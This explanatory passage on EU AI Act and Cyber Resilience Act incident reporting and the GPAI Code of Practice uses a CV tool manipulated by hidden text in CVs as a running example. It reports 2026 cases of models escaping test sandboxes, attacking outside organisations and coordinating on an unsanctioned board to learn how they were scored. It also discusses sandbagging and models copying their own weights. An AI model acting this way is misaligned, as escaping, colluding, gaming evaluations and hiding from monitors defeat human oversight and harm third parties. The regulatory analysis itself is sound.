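The European Commission was due to issue guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the guidance as a draft on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which reflects the 2026 amendment. The page gives 2 December 2027 as the date when reporting starts for Annex III systems. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the same date for all the duties concerning these systems. Both sources support the earlier conclusion that Article 73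 has no practical effect before then.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers report through a single online platform. Markovic (2026) reported on 14 September that the platform was live, in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. The national response team passes each notification to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the team may delay this on cybersecurity grounds in exceptional circumstances. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

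These duties cover the CV tool only if it is a product with digital elements, which probably includes software that employers install. The vulnerability must also be "actively exploited", meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. The researcher's test does not count, because it was done in good faith. The four shortlisted CVs might count, although it is debatable whether an applicant who wants an interview is a malicious actor. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's briefing *CRA reporting obligations* suggests considering a voluntary report when the classification is uncertain. If the company finds the four CVs at 10:00 on a Monday and treats them as exploitation, its early warning is due by 10:00 on Tuesday and its notification by 10:00 on Thursday.

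The reporting duty covers products already on the market, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. Addleshaw Goddard adds that the duty depends on what the manufacturer knows and does not require it to search older products. This gives a company some reason not to look through its old CVs. The AI Act partly counters this incentive, because Article 20 also applies to a provider that merely has reason to consider its system non-compliant, and Article 72 requires active monitoring.

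Even today's rules would not have required anyone to report EchoLeak as an actively exploited vulnerability, because nobody knew of an attack. The most serious flaws can therefore be missing from official statistics if a researcher finds them first. This is defensible, because early reports of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for hackers, but a low number of reports is poor evidence of security.

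The hidden text in this example does not expose anyone's data, so it is not a personal data breach, but it would be one if it made the tool reveal another applicant's details. The employer is normally the controller of applicants' data and must notify the authority of a breach, while the CV company, as its processor, must tell the employer without undue delay. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline for notifying the authority to 96 hours and requiring notice only of high-risk breaches, so companies should check whether lawmakers have adopted this change.

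### Preserving the evidence

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. However, Article 73(6) requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets alteration broadly, with examples that include software updates, changed log files and overwritten training data.

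The restriction in Article 73(6) could conflict with Article 20, which requires immediate correction. A provider can comply with both by saving a complete copy of the affected version and telling the authority what it is about to change before it installs the fix. Article 73(6) restricts investigations, not repairs, so it should not delay an urgent repair. But a provider that overwrites the faulty version may be unable to prove later what went wrong.

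Under the draft, providers should answer the authorities within 24 hours. An employer that identifies a serious incident should inform the provider within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the employer takes on the provider's reporting duties. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires some providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. This limit applies to providers of Annex III systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, and to medical devices. The draft applies it to financial firms that must report technology incidents under the rules for their sector. In its example, a firm whose lending model uses postcodes and systematically rejects people from minority neighbourhoods would still have to report the discrimination.

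### When discrimination is a serious incident

If the company had skipped the bias test and installed the filter for every customer, 70 more of every 1,000 qualified applicants with foreign-format CVs would have lost their place on a shortlist. Whether the company would have to report this depends on how one reads the part of the definition covering breaches of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights.

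That part of the definition does not include the word "serious", so on a literal reading even one discriminatory rejection caused by the tool could be a serious incident. The European Commission rejects this reading in its draft, under which providers should report only breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Under the draft, the tool need not make the final decision. It is enough that the tool discards highly qualified people on those grounds and the employer considers only those who pass.

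The draft argues for a high threshold on the grounds that a lower one would flood authorities with reports that require no action. The argument is reasonable, but "large scale" is not in the Act, and the draft gives no number. A provider often can't know the scale when the first complaint arrives. Reporting may also bring an investigation, since the market surveillance authority must pass reports about fundamental rights to equality bodies and similar organisations. Providers therefore have an incentive to conclude that their own breaches are too small to report.

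The 7-point gap is a borderline case. Under the draft, a system malfunctions if it fails to perform as its technical documentation states, so a gap above the documented tolerance would qualify. But a malfunction is reportable only if it leads to one of the four harms, and a gap does not prove unlawful discrimination. If the company waited for a court to decide, its report could be years late. It would be safer to report once the company has facts from which a court could presume discrimination and the effect extends to many vacancies.

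The deadline may also be two days instead of 15 if the incident is a "widespread infringement". This term includes an unlawful practice by one operator that harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at the same time. Discrimination by a tool sold across the EU could fit this definition, although the draft's examples of collective interests are the environment, public health and democratic institutions. A company with customers in three or more member states should therefore prepare to send an initial report within two days.

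Discrimination is also harder to detect than a breakdown. Users notice a crash within minutes and the logs record the time, but a tool that discriminates keeps producing scores, and each rejection looks normal. Suppose an employer receives 50 qualified applications with foreign-format CVs every month. The tool would reject about 11 of them at the old rate and about 14 or 15 with the filter. Chance alone typically moves the monthly figure by about 3, so the employer could not tell from one month that anything had changed. Over a year, the expected number of rejections rises from 132 to 174, too large an increase to plausibly be chance. Even then, somebody would have to judge which applicants were qualified, and rejected applicants cannot see how the tool treated others.

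Dating the incident is difficult for the same reason. In this version of the example, the company installs the filter on 1 March, an applicant complains on 10 April, and a quarterly check finds a significant gap on 30 June. A second sample confirms the gap on 20 July. The harm began on 1 March, but the Act counts the days from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The complaint alone probably does not establish awareness, because it concerns one person. Counting from 20 July would be risky, because the company already had statistical evidence on 30 June and knew that the filter changed how the tool read CVs.

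The most defensible choice is to count the deadline from 30 June, send an incomplete initial report on time and add the results from the second sample later. The company can still confirm a result with a fresh sample when deciding what to fix, but it should not delay a report to do so once a serious breach is reasonably likely. It should record who saw which result and when, because an authority may later dispute the date.

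### Closing the finding

Once the version that scores page images has passed its tests, the company releases it and tells employers which versions were affected, what the fix does and whether they need to install anything. It also identifies the vacancies in which an applicant with hidden text reached the shortlist, so that employers can reconsider the other applicants if the post is still open. It should not publish enough detail for someone to repeat the attack until customers have updated. Even automatic updates may miss a few computers, so the company has to check which versions are still in use.

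The company should then update the risk register's entry on hidden text with the researcher's report, the 14 successful CVs, the rejected filter and the new fix, with the date of each, and the revised likelihood. It should also add an entry for foreign-format CVs that the tool misreads, listing the head of data science as owner, the 5-point tolerance and a review whenever somebody changes the CV reader.

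The automated test suite should include the reported attack and several variations on it, to detect the weakness if a later version reintroduces it. The bias test should include enough foreign-format CVs to measure that group separately. Most importantly, the release procedure should require the group comparison after every security fix that changes the model's input.

The head of security and someone responsible for the bias results should both have to approve closing the finding, because the filter would have looked like a complete success on the security tests alone. The company can also invite the researcher to try the attack again. If the Cyber Resilience Act applies, the final report is due 14 days after the fix becomes available. A fix released on 20 May would require a final report by 3 June, even if some employers had not yet installed it and the finding was still open in the register.

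## Evaluating general-purpose models with systemic risk

If the language model inside the CV tool is among the most capable on the market, the laboratory that trained it has its own duties under the AI Act. For new models, these duties started in August 2025, more than two years before the high-risk rules apply to the CV company.

### Which models count

Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model's specifications don't show whether it has such capabilities, so Article 51 presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

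Engineers often estimate the training compute of a language model like this:

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^25 operations, so the model is presumed to pose systemic risk, although 6% more text hardly changes what it can do.

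The threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third of its previous level each year, a developer could match a model at the threshold after two years with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. The Act allows for this by letting the Commission adjust the threshold and designate models below it on other grounds, such as benchmark results or number of users. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

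The CV company does not take on these duties just by using the model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that trains a model further becomes its provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. For a model at the threshold, that is over 3 × 10^24 operations, far beyond the means of most recruitment software firms.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

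Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

Article 55 contains no test procedures or intervals. For those, most providers look to the Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers that the article covers. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code in 2025. Following the Code helps a company demonstrate compliance but is not conclusive evidence, and a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in another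 way.

### From the framework to the release decision

A signatory first writes a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks and justifies its criteria for accepting them. The signatory must also estimate in the framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its existing models have reached. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

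The company then identifies the model's risks. It must always assess these four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

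The provider must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. For each risk, it writes scenarios for how the harm could happen.

Evaluations can include question sets, simulated tasks, attacks by testers, and "uplift" studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model. Testers must bring out the model's full abilities, using at least the skill and tools a likely misuser would have. They must also minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. According to the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations.

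For each of the four mandatory risks, the company defines measurable levels of capability, called systemic risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must add a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that fail. Suppose a model reaches a higher tier when it completes 50% of a set of simulated network attacks. The model completes 44%, but the testers think better tools could add 10 percentage points. With that margin, the company should treat the model as having reached the tier.

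The laboratory may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess it again. The Code doesn't set the risk tiers itself, so the laboratory has much the same freedom in choosing them as the CV company has with its tolerances. But the laboratory's choices are easier to check, because the AI Office sees the framework and the results without having to ask.

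### Triggers, reports and deadlines

Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies in its framework. It can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power the model uses to answer, or the tools the model can use. The Code does not set specific values, so one company might test whenever training compute doubles and another every three months.

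A company has to complete a full assessment before release and put the results in a Model Report. In the report, it explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. The Office should have the report by release. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

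| Event | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| A year has passed since release, or the company has reason to doubt its framework | Review the framework and how well staff have followed it |
| Six months have passed since the last report on one of the company's most capable models | Send an updated report, with some exceptions |
| A planned change to the model undermines the case for accepting its risks | Finish a new assessment and report before releasing the change |
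| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Initial report within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model | Initial report within 5 days |
| Death | Initial report within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | Initial report within 15 days |
| An incident remains unresolved | Update at least every four weeks |
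| The company has resolved an incident | Final report within 60 days |

The incident deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. They resemble those in Article 73, but that article has no separate deadline for a cybersecurity breach. The company can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the company can show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

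The comparison with a reference model deserves scrutiny because the reference may never have been assessed under the Code. The company must find that its own model has no materially different risk scenarios, scores no higher on light benchmarks, and has no known differences that would increase the risk. But if the reference was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, the company only needs to know that model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

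### Outside evaluators

The Code requires qualified outsiders, as well as the company's own team, to evaluate the model. The outsiders must be independent of the company in finances, operations and management. They need adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, because safeguards can hide a model's capabilities.

A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, or if it searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The second exception is realistic because few people can test a model for biological risk, but it gives a company in a hurry little reason to search hard.

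After release, signatories must give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning where available, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

Access to a model's reasoning is less useful if the model reasons without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Code partly covers this by giving reasoning that has become less legible to humans as an example of what a Model Report to the AI Office should include.

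### Protecting the weights and assigning responsibility

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Each signatory therefore sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it aims to withstand. These must include insiders. They must also include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no prior access to the company. The Code counts the model itself as a possible insider, because it might copy its own weights or sabotage training.

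The listed measures include a register of every copy of the weights, strong encryption, checks at least every six months on who has access, and isolated environments, called sandboxes, for running the model. A company may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. The Code covers spy agencies, which have far more than €1 million to spend, only through a general reference to other attackers the company expects. A laboratory with one of the world's best models should expect attacks from them. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model weaker than one whose weights anybody can download, since a thief would gain little from it.

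Commitment 8 assigns the four responsibilities that the earlier advice to the CV company drew on. A signatory presumably meets its main measure if a board committee oversees systemic risk, the executives who run research or products own it, another executive supports and monitors the work, and an audit function reports to the board. The monitoring executive must not also run research or product development, because the executives who own the risk have the most to gain from a release, although they are also best placed to stop one.

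According to the European Commission's report on Commitment 8, this measure needs more clarification than those on resources and risk culture, so the report adds a detailed checklist. The resources include computing power, without which a monitoring team would have to accept the research department's test results without checking them.

### Where bias stands

Discrimination is not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The Code mentions non-discrimination among the examples a company draws on when it lists possible risks, and "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that can cause systemic risk. The company then decides whether the risk is systemic. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities.

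Bias in hiring would probably not count as a systemic risk under the Code, which requires such a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The hiring studies described earlier found unequal treatment in small and old models as well as in advanced ones. Wide reach cannot make up for this under the Code, even if a biased model is behind hundreds of recruitment tools. A laboratory could therefore list bias in hiring, conclude that it is not systemic and not test for it further.

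The rest of the Act does not fill the gap either, because Article 4a allows model providers to look for bias without requiring it, and Article 10 covers only high-risk systems.

Bias can also fall under the rules on incident reporting. If a model's involvement leads, even indirectly, to a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights, and the breach amounts to a serious incident, the signatory must send an initial report within 15 days. A signatory may therefore have to report discrimination that it never had to test for, and it will usually depend on customers such as the CV company to learn of it.

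### Should the builders carry the burden?

The case for leaving bias testing to the companies that build on a model is that discrimination depends on how the model is used. The laboratory does not know which vacancies a CV-screening tool covers, what employers add to the prompt or where the recruitment company sets the cut-off, all of which can change the result. It also could not test every product its customers might build. Concentrating on weapons and cyberattacks lets its scarce evaluators work on harms that a recruitment company could neither detect nor prevent.

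However, only the laboratory can change how it trains the model, and usually only the laboratory can search the training data for the cause of a problem. A hundred recruitment companies may each pay for much the same test and then have no way to fix what they find.

Separate tests also miss harm that builds up across products. Suppose three employers use three CV tools, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of qualified women. If the tools make independent errors, 0.8% of qualified women who apply to all three employers (0.2³) are rejected by all three. If the tools share a model that makes the same errors in each, the figure can reach 20%. Each company's own test shows 20% in both cases, so none of them would notice the difference.

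The stronger argument is for the laboratory and the CV company to share the testing. The company still has to test its finished tool, since nobody else can. But the laboratory could run matched-input tests on a few common uses, such as hiring and lending, and give customers the results. Customers now get such results only if they negotiate for them or the laboratory chooses to publish them.

### Two company policies beside the Code

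The safety policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had before the Code existed show how far a company's own list of risks can differ from the mandatory one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It put nuclear and radiological threats in a less developed research category and no longer tracked persuasion. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research done by AI, but none for cyberattacks or manipulation.

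Anthropic's policy was more specific than the Code about when to test. It called for a comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute in risky areas had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements since training had accumulated. OpenAI's policy combined automated tests, which could run often, with deeper investigations, similar to the Code's light and full assessments. At both companies, senior staff made the final decision on release.

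A signatory has to assess all four of the Code's risks, including any that its earlier policy left out. Someone checking a current framework could therefore start with manipulation, where these two companies had the most to add, and look for a measurable risk tier, the test that shows whether a model has reached it, and the safeguard that then applies.

### Why results are hard to compare

Even when providers must assess the same risk, their results may not be comparable. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI in October 2026, finds that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when they evaluate biological risks. It attributes this to the discretion that current requirements give providers. The Code, for example, lets them express a risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", a cell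 in a grid or a probability distribution.

Different baselines can distort a comparison between two companies' results, even if both report numbers. In a hypothetical uplift study, 30% of novices complete a laboratory task with the model's help, 20% with an internet search and 5% with only a textbook. A company that uses the search group as its baseline would report that the model multiplies the success rate by 1.5, while one that uses the textbook group would report a factor of 6.

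GovAI also finds that evaluations concentrate on ordinary public releases and cover "trusted access" programmes less consistently. These programmes can give selected users a version of the model with different safeguards. The Code's definition of a model already includes versions with few or no safeguards, so practice seems to lag behind the Code. GovAI's third concern is that outsiders can see little of how companies monitor biological risks and respond to new findings.

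Of its nine recommendations, GovAI prioritises evaluating trusted access, setting up monitoring and incident reporting for biological risk, testing how well safeguards withstand misuse, linking each capability threshold to a named response, and reporting uplift in a standard format. The standard format would be the easiest improvement to make. Companies could still use different tests, but the AI Office could at least see when a difference between two models' results comes from the baseline. Some of the recommendations depend on new guidance from the Office or a revised Code.

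### Enforcement since August 2026

Articles 91 to 93 allow the Commission, acting through the AI Office, to request information from a model's provider and to evaluate the model if that information is insufficient. The Commission can also require safeguards, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

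The requests followed two incidents that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The evaluator METR investigated the OpenAI case and found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

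Both incidents happened during tests, which shows a tension in the Code. A good evaluation gives a model tools, time and few safeguards, which also make an escape more dangerous. The sandbox is therefore as important to the evaluation as the questions, and a signatory should test it before putting a capable model inside.

On 11 September, a spokesman for the Commission said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By 9 October, the Commission had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). According to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

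According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked more questions in November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission has issued no findings or fines so far. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

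Uuk also describes an open letter in which three organisations, with several researchers and members of the European Parliament, called for the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. This is a fair criticism of the Code, because five samples from an evaluation cannot reveal a test that the company left out, even if they can reveal one that was badly scored.

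### Does the Act reach a test that goes wrong?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If the models involved were unreleased, the companies can argue that the Act did not yet apply.

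The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An escape that leads to an attack on another company's live servers is unlikely to qualify as such testing, because the Act defines it as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The Code also extends risk management to development before release, although a voluntary code cannot widen the law.

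The Commission may be able to act without settling the point. Both companies have other models on the market. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss with a similar model is a reason to update a released model's report if it materially undermines the case for accepting the released model's risks. The AI Office can ask whether the companies reconsidered those reports after the summer. If a court later read the exclusion broadly, the break-ins themselves would go unpunished under the Act, but the AI Office could still check whether the companies learned from them.

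### Systems built by the model's own provider

The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office powers over the AI systems it supervises, such as a CV tool sold by the laboratory itself. A national authority would supervise the CV company's tool, even if both tools ran on the same model. National authorities also still supervise some systems that model developers build, including those in regulated products and critical infrastructure.

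Under Articles 75a to 75d, in the text from the Future of Life Institute, the Office can act on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can order a company to explain its system, give access to it and preserve data. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, if necessary with a court's authorisation and police help. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention inspections of premises, so the Office has more explicit powers over a laboratory's CV tool than over the model inside it.

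If a national authority has good grounds to suspect a breach, it can ask the Office to assess the matter, and the Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers. The company can offer commitments, which the Office can make binding instead of continuing the case. Otherwise, the Office sends the company its preliminary findings before deciding whether there was a breach. It must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, and it normally has five years to act after a breach ends. Until the high-risk rules start, these powers will mostly concern prohibited practices and transparency.

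The Commission has drafted procedural rules on time limits and on how companies under investigation can see the Office's file. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supports both parts. It asks for equal treatment of the parties on procedural time limits and for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information, which could matter to a former employee who reveals an unreported bias test. The draft covers only AI systems, so it would not govern an investigation into OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.
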